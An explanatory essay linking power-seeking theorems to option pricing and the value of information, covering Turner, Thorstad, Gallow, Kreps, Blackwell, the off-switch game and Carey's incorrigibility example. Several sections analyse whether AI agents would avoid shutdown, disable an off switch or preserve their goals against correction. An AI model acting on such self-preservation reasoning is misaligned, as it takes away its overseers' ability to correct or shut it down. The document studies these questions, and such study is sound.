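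Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They note that DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designer assigns to items. A better explorer can find a sword several rooms away, so the designer can get it to go there by changing the reward for swords. They speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

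The result also depends on which outcomes the modeller counts. At the start of the game the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the modeller counts actions, an agent that maximises a reward for its first move will choose one of the other four under at least four times as many reward functions as it will climb down. But if every action except climbing down led to death, and the modeller counted the later situations the player could reach, most reward functions would favour climbing down.

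In his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that because most agents' goals conflict with ours, an agent would very probably resist correction. In May 2023 he added a warning to his informal account of the original theorems. He still thought the theorems were beautiful and correct in their narrow technical claims, but he called them "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His main reason was that they give an unrealistic picture of reward. In training, rewards change the network that produces an agent's behaviour, and the trained agent need not have reward, or whatever the reward function describes, as its goal.

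He thought the work on retargetability treated reward more realistically. It partly answers his own criticism, since it needs only a link between the training settings and the resulting behaviour. Different reward functions might give an advanced system correspondingly different goals, but Turner and Tadepalli label this idea as speculation.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a broader set of objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). To support the fear that AI systems will take control from humanity for good, he argues, one must show that many agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered people. It isn't enough to show that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue some of it. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob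 a bank even if he could get away with it.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad finds little in them to suggest that agents would disempower humans. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open can even be reassuring. By their own account, a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because it cannot undo the damage. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering humans might also close options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

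Thorstad's objection about designers challenges the counting itself. An agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what it would do if its rewards were shuffled. The count can therefore predict behavior only if the people and environments that shape the agent could easily have given it one of the shuffled goals instead. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of the four acts, helping comes out best only a quarter of the time, but that gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs a separate argument.

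He also thinks the models assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet simple enough for a basic reinforcement-learning model to describe. A more sophisticated agent might weigh reasons for and against shutdown instead of treating it as one state among many.

Thorstad's strongest example uses the theorem to argue against its usual conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is that agents really would enter, in which case developers have an easy way to make them safe. The other is that agents would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same,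 in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

The formula for correlated choices explains why the second response is more plausible. Suppose a patient agent must choose between a Dreamland with 100 states and a room with two, and can settle in any of them. If all 102 rewards are independent, its favourite state is in Dreamland 98% of the time. If the 100 Dreamland states share a single reward, they amount to one choice, and the figure falls to one third. The theorem's shuffles move rewards between states, so the Dreamland states no longer all share one. Whoever draws up the list of states can therefore change the result without changing anything that matters to the agent. This doesn't show that real agents would accept shutdown, because the futures open to a running system may well differ in value for most goals.

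Neither Turner's later verdict nor Thorstad's critique is an objection to the proofs. Tarsney's 2025 paper based the argument on comparisons between sets of lotteries instead, but its general result still assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random without favouring any outcome, and Thorstad rejects that kind of neutrality about designers. This left the empirical question of which goals, if any, training gives an AI system, and how often those goals make the additional futures worth what the system would have to do to keep them.

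## Why uncertainty raises the value of a choice, and when it does not

When possible rewards spread further apart, an agent that can pick the best of several futures gains on average, but an agent with only one future does not. A call option shows the same effect. If the share in the one-step example can go to 140 or 60 instead of 120 or 80, the call with a strike of 100 pays 40 or 0, and its price doubles from 10 to 20, while the share still costs 100. The share's owner could gain more or lose more by the same amount, but the lower price of 60 doesn't hurt the call's holder, because she wouldn't exercise the call at either 80 or 60.

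### Volatility and the price of a call

In the formula of Black and Scholes, the price of a call rises with volatility at the rate

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \sigma} = S\sqrt{T}\,N'(d_1)$$

where $N'(d_1)$ is the height of the standard normal bell curve at $d_1$. Traders call this rate vega, and it is never negative. For a share at 100, with a year to expiry and no interest, the formula gives these call prices:

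| Volatility | Strike 80 | Strike 100 | Strike 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 21.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 26.4 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 39.0 | 31.1 | 25.0 |

With a strike of 80 and a volatility of 10%, the call is worth almost exactly the 20 its holder could collect now. With a strike of 120, all the value comes from volatility. Raising volatility from 20% to 21% adds about 0.40 to the call with a strike of 100, 0.29 at 120 and 0.19 at 80. A European put with the same strike and expiry gains exactly as much as the call.

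The result holds beyond the Black–Scholes model. Bergman, Grundy and Wiener (1996), in *General Properties of Option Prices*, proved that higher volatility never lowers the price of a claim with a convex payoff, provided that the share price moves without jumps and its volatility depends only on the date and the current price. A convex payoff gains more from a good surprise than it loses from an equal bad one. Without those conditions on the share price, a call can be worth less when the share price is higher. In one of their examples, a share grows at the riskless rate above a certain price but can jump upwards below it, so a call with a high enough strike has value only while the share is below that price.

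### What counts as more uncertainty

A result that covers any distribution of final prices needs a definition of "more uncertain". The usual one is the mean-preserving spread, from Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970). It moves some probability from the middle of a distribution outwards in both directions, keeping the average the same. Merton's *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) contains the basic theorem that such a spread never lowers the value of a call or a put.

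*When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen, 2007) gives a short proof with three prices, in which probability moves from the middle price to the lower and higher ones. If all three prices are on the same side of the strike, the call's payoff is a straight line across them, so its average doesn't change. If the strike is between the lowest and highest prices, the payoff bends upwards at the strike, so the average rises.

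Extra risk may leave an option's value unchanged. In Rasmusen's example, a share trades at 40 and a call option on it has a strike price of 50. If some of the probability around 40 moves to prices between 10 and 15 and between 45 and 49, the share is riskier but the call is worth the same, because the chances of ending above 50 haven't changed.

Variance is an unreliable substitute for the mean-preserving spread. Rasmusen compares an asset that will be worth 7 with probability 0.8 or 12 with probability 0.2 with another that will be worth 0 with probability 0.2 or 10 with probability 0.8. Both average 8, but the second has a variance of 16 and the first only 4. A call with a strike of 11 still has a higher average payoff on the first asset, 0.2 compared with 0, because the second asset's extra variance is all on the downside, where the call pays nothing anyway.

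Whether a wider spread raises an option's value also depends on whose probabilities define the spread. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, showed by example that Merton's result can fail, because investors may pay different amounts for the same payoff in different circumstances. Suppose next year will bring a boom, a normal year or a slump with equal probability. A dollar paid next year only if there is a boom costs 0.20 today, a dollar paid only in a normal year costs 0.30, and a dollar paid only in a slump, when people need it most, costs 0.50.

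| | Boom | Normal year | Slump | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | 80 | 130 | 90 | 100 |
| Share B | 130 | 55 | 115 | 100 |
| Call on A, strike 120 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Call on B, strike 120 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shares A and B both average 100, and B is a mean-preserving spread of A, but the call on B is cheaper because it pays in a boom. As Bergman and colleagues explain, Merton's conclusion does hold if the spread is in the risk-neutral probabilities. An agent that only wants the highest average payoff by its own odds can use those odds in place of the risk-neutral probabilities.

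### Learning before choosing

Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 or a gamble that yields 0 or 20 with equal probability. If it has to choose without learning more, it averages 10 either way. If it learns the gamble's outcome before choosing, it takes the gamble when the outcome is 20 and the sure 10 otherwise, so it averages 15.

An imperfect forecast gives an intermediate result. Suppose a forecaster is right 75% of the time, whichever way the gamble will turn out. After a good forecast, the gamble is worth 15 on average and the agent takes it. After a bad one, the gamble is worth 5 and the agent takes the sure 10. Its average is 12.5. If the gamble pays −10 or 30 instead, the figures are:

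| What the agent knows when it chooses | Gamble on 0 or 20 | Gamble on −10 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 10 | 10 |
| A forecast that is right 75% of the time | 12.5 | 15 |
| The outcome | 15 | 20 |

The first row shows no gain from the wider gamble. Uncertainty that remains until after the choice adds no value for an agent that cares only about its average result, and a risk-averse agent would accept a lower average to be rid of it. Uncertainty adds value only when at least some of it is resolved while the agent can still act.

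Having the choice is exactly equivalent to owning the sure 10 plus a right to swap it for the gamble, which is a call on the gamble with a strike of 10. When the agent learns the outcome first, that call is worth 5. With the forecast, the agent's estimate of the gamble moves to 5 or 15, half as far from 10 as the true outcomes, so the call is worth half as much. The counterpart of a share's volatility is therefore how far the agent's estimate is likely to move before it has to choose. A future can be extremely uncertain and still score low on this measure if the agent will learn nothing relevant to it before choosing.

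### Beliefs in the place of prices

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the gamble will pay 20. Its best choice is then worth the larger of 10 and $20p$, which is flat up to one half and rises after that. With any number of actions, write $U(a,\omega)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in state of the world $\omega$. The value of the best choice, as a function of beliefs, is

$$V(p) = \max_a \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,U(a,\omega)$$

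Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in $p$ (or a plane, with more than two states). $V$ is the highest of these lines at each point, so it can only bend upwards. This makes $V$ convex in beliefs, just as a call's payoff is convex in the share price. Information spreads beliefs out without changing their average. The forecast, for example, moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Because $V$ is convex, its average after the news is at least its value before, which is Good's theorem again. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, calls this gain the value of information.

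The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everyone. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up a definition by which one experiment is more informative than a second if every result attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. His theorem, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it, shows that several conditions amount to the same thing. Three of them are:

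- Someone who has the better signal can produce the worse one by adding noise.
- The better signal is worth at least as much in every decision problem, whatever the agent believed beforehand.
- From any starting belief, the beliefs that the better signal leads to are a mean-preserving spread of those that the worse one leads to.

A forecast that is right 75% of the time ranks above one that is right 60% of the time, because reversing a random 30% of the first forecaster's messages produces the second. But many pairs of information sources can't be ranked this way. A week in a hospital and a week in a law office would teach the graduate with a place at medical school different things, and which is more useful depends on the choice she faces.

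A better signal can also be worth no more than a worse one. In one of the textbook's exercises, a second, independent 75% forecast adds nothing, and the same is true of the 10-or-gamble choice. If the forecasts agree, the agent does what it would have done after the first. If they disagree, the odds return to even and both actions are worth 10. The average stays at 12.5, just as an option gains nothing from a price spread that does not cross the strike. A third forecast does help, raising the average to about 13.4.

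### More options do not always make information more valuable

Having more options does not always make learning more valuable to an agent. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2022) gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first she can only put on a cast or do nothing. If the insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when she is confident of a displaced fracture, all information remains at least as valuable to her as before. If it instead covers a programme of exercises, a test result that moves her beliefs slightly may become worthless, because the exercises are a reasonable treatment across a range of intermediate beliefs.

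A cautious third action has the same effect on the agent choosing between a sure 10 and the 0-or-20 gamble. Suppose this action pays 8 when the gamble would pay 0 and 16 when it would pay 20. An agent that knows only the odds now gets 12 on average instead of 10. One that knows the outcome never uses the new action and still averages 15. The new action cuts the value of full information from 5 to 3 and that of the 75% forecast from 2.5 to 0.5. If the third action were instead a bet on the opposite outcome, paying 20 when the gamble pays 0 and nothing otherwise, it would raise the value of full information to 10.

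De Lara proves that every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision whose payoff is added on. Just making more actions available usually doesn't meet this condition. A large set of futures and a flow of news can therefore partly substitute for each other, and adding up their separate benefits may count the same advantage twice.

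### Where more uncertainty stops helping

The rule that volatility helps an option's holder carries over to an agent when the average stays the same, the loss is limited, and the agent is free to act after it learns. A listed call on a traded share comes close to meeting all three conditions by design, but an agent's futures may fail any of them.

A change that makes a future more uncertain often makes it worse on average too, which can lower the value of a choice. Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 or a gamble that is equally likely to pay 0 or 20. If it learns the gamble's outcome before choosing, it averages 15. If the gamble instead pays −10 or 18, the outcomes are further apart, but the gamble's mean falls from 10 to 4 and the agent's average falls to 14. Ewald and Taub (2022), in *Real options, risk aversion and markets*, find a related effect in firms' projects. Investors demand a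 higher return for risk that moves with the whole market, so if a project's expected earnings stay the same, more of this risk lowers what the project is worth today. Ewald and Taub show that this can reduce the value of an option to invest and lead the firm to invest sooner, contrary to the usual view that volatility raises the option's value and delays investment.

The second condition fails when someone else has the right to the gains. Suppose the agent owns the gamble but has promised a partner everything it brings in above 10. On the 0-or-20 gamble the agent gets 0 or 10, an average of 5. On the wider one it gets −10 or 10, an average of 0. Lenders are in a similar position, since at best they get back what they are owed. The floor can also fail when the fallback depends on the same events as the gamble. If the "sure" 10 turns into −10 whenever the gamble does, an agent that foresees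 the bad outcome has no better alternative, so foreseeing it has no value.

Learning the outcome helps only if the agent can still act on it. A graduate who finds out that she dislikes medicine after she has signed a binding contract gains nothing from the discovery. Partial freedom gives part of the benefit. If the agent has only an even chance of being able to switch once it knows the outcome, the choice between 10 and the 0-or-20 gamble is worth 12.5, the same as with the 75% forecast.

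Blackwell's guarantee, like Good's theorem, covers only free information, and it can fail when other people learn the news too. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 20, and they know that hail will destroy one of the crops but not which. They can agree to share the surviving crop and have 10 each for certain. But if a public forecast identifies the farm that will be hit before they agree, the other farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces a gamble between 0 and 20, and if they dislike risk, both would prefer no forecast.

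Finally, the agent has to interpret the information correctly. Suppose the sure amount is 14 and the agent believes a forecaster is right 95% of the time, when he is right only 60% of the time. After a good forecast, it takes the gamble, which it believes is worth 19 but is worth 12. It averages 13 overall, less than the 14 it would have received by ignoring the forecast. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) studies ways of updating beliefs under which more information never makes the agent worse off. For a given decision problem, these rules lead to essentially the same behavior as updating correctly while ignoring certain actions. An agent that is supposed to profit from uncertainty therefore has little room for error in how it updates its beliefs.

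### When the odds themselves are unknown

The example assumed even odds, but nobody can supply the odds for most of the futures open to an agent. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers known odds to unknown ones. In a common model, the agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each plan by its lowest average payoff within that range, a rule known as max-min.

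Suppose the chance that the gamble pays 20 could be anything from 30% to 70%, and the agent values each plan at the least favourable odds. If it must choose without learning more, it values the gamble at 6 and takes the sure 10. If it will learn the outcome before choosing, its plan is worth 13. That value falls to 11 if the chance could be anything from 10% to 90%, and to 10 if the agent knows nothing about the odds. With the original 30% to 70% range, widening the payoffs from 0 and 20 to −10 and 30 raises the plan's value from 13 to 16. This agent therefore gains from a wider spread of outcomes but not from a wider range of possible odds, which lowers the value of its plan.

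However, ambiguity makes the right to refuse more valuable. An agent stuck with the 0-or-20 gamble would value it at 10 if the odds were known to be even, and at 6 if the chance of getting 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Being able to swap the gamble for the sure 10 after learning the outcome adds 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. The whole position is still worth less to such an agent under ambiguity, at 13 rather than 15.

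Blackwell's ranking of experiments still partly holds. *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) extends his theorem to rules of this type. In *Blackwell without Priors* (2025), which uses no prior probabilities, one experiment is robustly more informative than another if and only if the second is a linear transformation of the first. This order ranks every pair that Blackwell's ranks, and some that his leaves unranked.

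Information can't hurt a max-min agent that fixes a complete plan in advance, since one of its possible plans is to ignore the information, but it can hurt an agent that reconsiders after each message. Suppose a gamble pays 20 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and the sure alternative pays 9. The agent prefers the gamble, which is worth 10. Someone then offers to tell it, for free, whether the fair coin matched a second coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 10% to 90%. If the coins matched, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads. If they differed, it equals one minus that chance. Either way, the probability of heads goes from exactly one half to somewhere between 10% and 90%. The gamble is now worth only 2 in the worst case, so an agent that hears the message takes the 9, when by refusing the message it would have kept a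 gamble it valued at 10.

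## Whether uncertainty about goals acts like volatility

So far the agent has known what it wanted and has been unsure only of how things would turn out. Goals can also be uncertain, in three ways. An observer may not know the agent's goal although the agent does. The agent may be unsure of its own goal and expect to find out. Or the goal may change without the agent learning anything. A 30% chance that the graduate will pick law over medicine next year could describe any of these, but it gives her a reason to keep both careers open only if she expects to learn something about what she wants.

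### When only the observer is unsure

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an observer could predict about a superintelligent agent while knowing nothing about its desires. He assigns each way the world could go (a "world") a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are drawn independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. The agent knows its own numbers and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow also lets the agent care about how a result comes about, so no two acts lead to exactly the same world.

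On these assumptions the observer cannot rule out any act, because every act is best for infinitely many possible desires. If desires are random and there are two acts, each is better half the time, however different they are. With $n$ acts, the chance that the agent picks any given one is at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is a quarter for three acts and an eighth for four.

With three or more acts, the agent need not be equally likely to choose each one. If the numbers for all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

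The reason is that chance averages desires out. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and another to any of four. The expected utility of the certain act is one random draw, with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the act with two possible worlds it is the average of two draws, and a high one and a low one partly cancel, so the standard deviation falls to about $0.71\sigma$. With four worlds it falls to $0.5\sigma$. In general, if act $A$ leads to world $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, the standard deviation is

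$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The certain act has the most extreme scores, so it is the best of the three more often than either of the others, and also the worst more often. These three acts happen to produce exactly the percentages in Gallow's illustration. With only two acts, an extreme score hurts as often as it helps, so the odds stay even.

This somewhat resembles volatility, since a wider spread gives an act a better chance of being the best. But multiplying $\sigma$ by ten changes none of the percentages, whereas it would greatly raise the price of an option. More importantly, the spread is in the observer's beliefs. The agent knows its goal before its first move, so it has no reason to wait to learn it. The same is true of the average over goals in POWER.

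The prediction also depends on how the observer lists the worlds. If he splits the certain act's one world into two equally likely worlds that differ in a small detail, and draws a separate number for each, that act loses its advantage over the act with two outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland showed the same weakness in counting states.

### Waiting for a prize

Gallow illustrates choice over time with a game that offers one prize a day. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the agent must end up with one of them, it has ten possible plans, and an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer any of them. Only one plan involves taking the first prize, so the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

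Gallow gets this result for two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose later and treats that as fixed. It then compares today's prize with the best of the later ones, which is usually better. He concludes that, other things being equal, agents with random desires lean towards choices that allow more choices later.

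But the agent in this game gets no time value from waiting. If it wants the fourth prize, it knows that on the first day, and it would lose nothing by signing a contract for that prize and giving up the other nine. It passes up the first prize because it is waiting for the one it already wants, though an observer might well mistake this for valuing flexibility.

Gallow limits the result further by noting that a tendency towards having more choices isn't a tendency towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most plans begin by playing, so a resolute agent with random desires will probably play. The tendency towards more choices can also conflict with the tendency to leave less to chance, because a plan with many later choices may depend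 on how other people respond.

He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, four of the five goals on Bostrom's list. Throughout, he assumes for the sake of argument that the agent has desires and that its makers leave them to chance.

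### When the agent will learn what it wants

An agent that is unsure of its own goal does have a reason to wait. Suppose the graduate's choice is like the earlier one between a sure 10 and a gamble. Law is worth 10 to her, and medicine will turn out to be worth either 16 or 4, with equal probability. Keeping both careers open until she knows how she feels about medicine is then worth 3 more on average than committing today.

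Economists have a theory of such choices that doesn't require observing the tastes. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) began with a person's ranking of menus, which are sets of things from which she will choose later. Someone who knows her tastes should value a menu exactly as much as the best thing on it. Someone who strictly prefers a menu of medicine and law to either one alone acts as if she were unsure which she will want.

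Kreps imposed two conditions on the ranking. Adding items to a menu never makes it worse, and if some items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after other items have enlarged it. He proved that anyone whose ranking over a finite set of menus meets these conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu $M$ at

$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

where $u_s(x)$ is the worth of item $x$ under taste $s$, with the probability of that taste already multiplied in. This is the familiar average of a maximum, derived from choices between menus instead of assumed.

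Many different lists of tastes can fit the same ranking of menus. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, narrowed this down by letting menus contain lotteries. If the person's ranking of mixtures of menus meets suitable conditions, an observer can infer from her choices which tastes she considers possible. The observer cannot infer how likely she thinks each taste is, because halving the probability of a taste and doubling all the payoffs under it leaves every menu's value unchanged. Menu choices therefore don't let an observer calculate these probabilities the way an option's market price lets a trader calculate implied volatility.

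Uncertainty about goals adds option value only if the agent learns more about them before it chooses. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a standard result about Markov decision processes. If an agent cannot learn more about its reward function, it can replace the possible reward functions with their average without changing its behavior. Uncertainty about its goal is then worth no more to the agent than uncertainty about a gamble whose outcome it learns only after choosing.

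### Letting a human decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to analyse when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to her, where $U$ may be negative, and it has three choices. It can act at once, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch.

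A human who knows $U$ and decides rationally allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is the average payoff of a call on $U$ with a strike of zero. Without her help, the robot can get only the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. If its belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the value of waiting is

$$E[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,N(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,N'(\mu/\sigma)$$

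where $N$ and $N'$ are the cumulative probability and the bell curve from the Black–Scholes formula. These are some values:

| Mean of $U$ | Best result without asking | Value of waiting, $\sigma = 1$ | Gain from waiting, $\sigma = 1$ | Gain from waiting, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Here uncertainty about a goal acts like volatility, because the gain behaves like time value. The gain rises with the spread and is largest when the robot is indifferent between acting and switching off. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative.

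The arrangement differs from a listed call in that the human, rather than the robot that benefits, exercises the option. The robot gains from her decision only because its goal in the model is to maximise her utility. Turner and colleagues found that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but their agents already know their reward functions, so they learn nothing about their goals when someone reaches for the off switch.

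Her decision also has to depend on $U$. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of $E[U]$, which could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A human who makes mistakes falls between this case and one who is always right, and a robot that is fairly confident that acting is good will act without waiting for even a quite competent human. Suppose she does the opposite of what is best a fixed fraction of the time, and $\sigma$ is 1. If the mean of $U$ is 0, the robot should still wait as long as she is right more often than not. If the mean is 1, it should wait only if she errs less than about 7% of the time, and if the mean is 2, less than about 0.4%.

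Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that she allows the action and $\pi'$ for its slope. The gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. Their example of a case where the second term wins is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human first communicate a preference, from which the robot estimates her utilities, and comes to a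 similar conclusion. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch.

Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot becomes less useful once its uncertainty exceeds what the evidence supports. Similarly, a trader who overestimates volatility values the option more highly, but its payoffs don't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their model the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

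### Errors in the agent's model of its goal

The table shows the gain from waiting as the robot calculates it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when that calculation starts from a mistake. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In his example, an AI system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path. The risky path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, in which case the system believes that the risky path is worth 2 or 54.

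A system without the error benefits from human advice. The risky path averages −24, so without advice it would take the safe path and get 1. If it knew her preferences, it would get 2 or 1, an average of 1.5. The faulty system is just as unsure of her preferences, but it prefers the risky path either way, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Her advice is worthless to it, just as the right to refuse was worthless to the holder of the call with a strike of 70, and it will ignore an order to shut down for the same reason.

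The faulty system and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The human can't make up for that elsewhere in the game. But if the engineers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, she can tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it doesn't, which gives an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty system can find a path where nobody can give the order.

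Carey also tries rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound system shut down. A reward equal to what the system would have gained by continuing leaves it nearly indifferent, so a trivial benefit is enough to make it avoid the button. He concludes that the theorems cannot replace a working shutdown button, since people want the button mostly for occasions when something else has gone wrong. This does not refute the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. But the theorem then applies only if the robot is uncertain among possible goals that include the true one and differ in which action is best.

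### When the goal will change

Goals can also change without the agent learning anything about what it was after. Suppose that the career that serves the graduate's present goal is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. She might expect to learn, with probability 30%, that law is the right career for that goal. Or she might be certain that medicine is, but expect that with probability 30% a year in the city will change what she cares about and lead her to choose law. By her present goal, the values are:

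| What may happen before she chooses (30% chance) | Commit to medicine now | Keep both open |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that law serves her goal better | 7 | 10 |
| Her goal changes and she chooses law | 10 | 7 |

An observer who watches only what she does next year will see her pick law 30% of the time in both cases. But flexibility is worth 3 to her in the top row, while in the bottom row she would give up as much as 3 to be rid of it. If the 30% rises to 50%, both amounts rise to 5. A less predictable goal therefore makes flexibility more valuable to her in the top row and more harmful in the bottom row, where someone else, in effect, holds the right to choose late.

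Kreps's first condition rules out a preference for the smaller menu. The framework of Dekel and his co-authors allows this preference by giving some possible tastes a negative weight.

An agent may expect both to learn about the world and to change its goal. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble on 0 or 20, the agent will learn the gamble's outcome before choosing. With a stable goal, staying free to choose is worth 15. If its goal reverses, it will pick the smaller amount, and its choices will average 5. With a probability $q$ of reversal, staying free is worth $15 - 10q$ by its present goal. It should bind itself to the sure 10 only if a reversal is more likely than not.

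An agent can benefit from binding itself even when its goal stays the same. In Gallow's puzzle "Pay for Ignorance", an agent wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over 1, and nothing otherwise. The agent always picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it knew the prediction, it would keep the 1 paperclip, so the predictor would have given it nothing. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, hands over the 1, and ends up with 9. If it could bind itself in advance to handing over the 1, it would end up with 99.

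Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom supposed. Suppose an agent will choose between $a$ and $b$, and changing its desires would make it choose $a$. It compares one world, in which its desires change and it chooses $a$, with the better of two others, in which it keeps its desires and chooses $a$ or $b$. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times in three. The lean comes from averaging a maximum, which is also what makes options valuable, but it depends on the decision, and Gallow does not claim that it holds for every one.

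Whether an agent will accept correction then depends on how it interprets the correction. The robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision as evidence about the goal it already had. An agent that sees the same intervention as replacing its goal has a reason to prevent it, and Gallow notes that such an agent may be unwilling to let people shut it down to change its desires.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

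Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in their abstract that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the failure comes only after the agent has stopped having that goal.

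A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion thread answers with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press, because she still wants the wall blue and is passing up a necessary means. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent should not normally deprive itself of means it will need, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The critic replies that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure comes.

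The critic is right about an agent that ranks whole futures by its present goal. Marian ranks a future with an unfinished wall lower today, whatever she will think of it tomorrow. Decision trees use the same method, as does the graduate's table, where committing to medicine scores 10 and keeping both careers open scores 7. Southan conceded in the thread that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational. The paper's claim is only that abandoning one is not irrational, and he did not offer it as a prediction of what agents will do.

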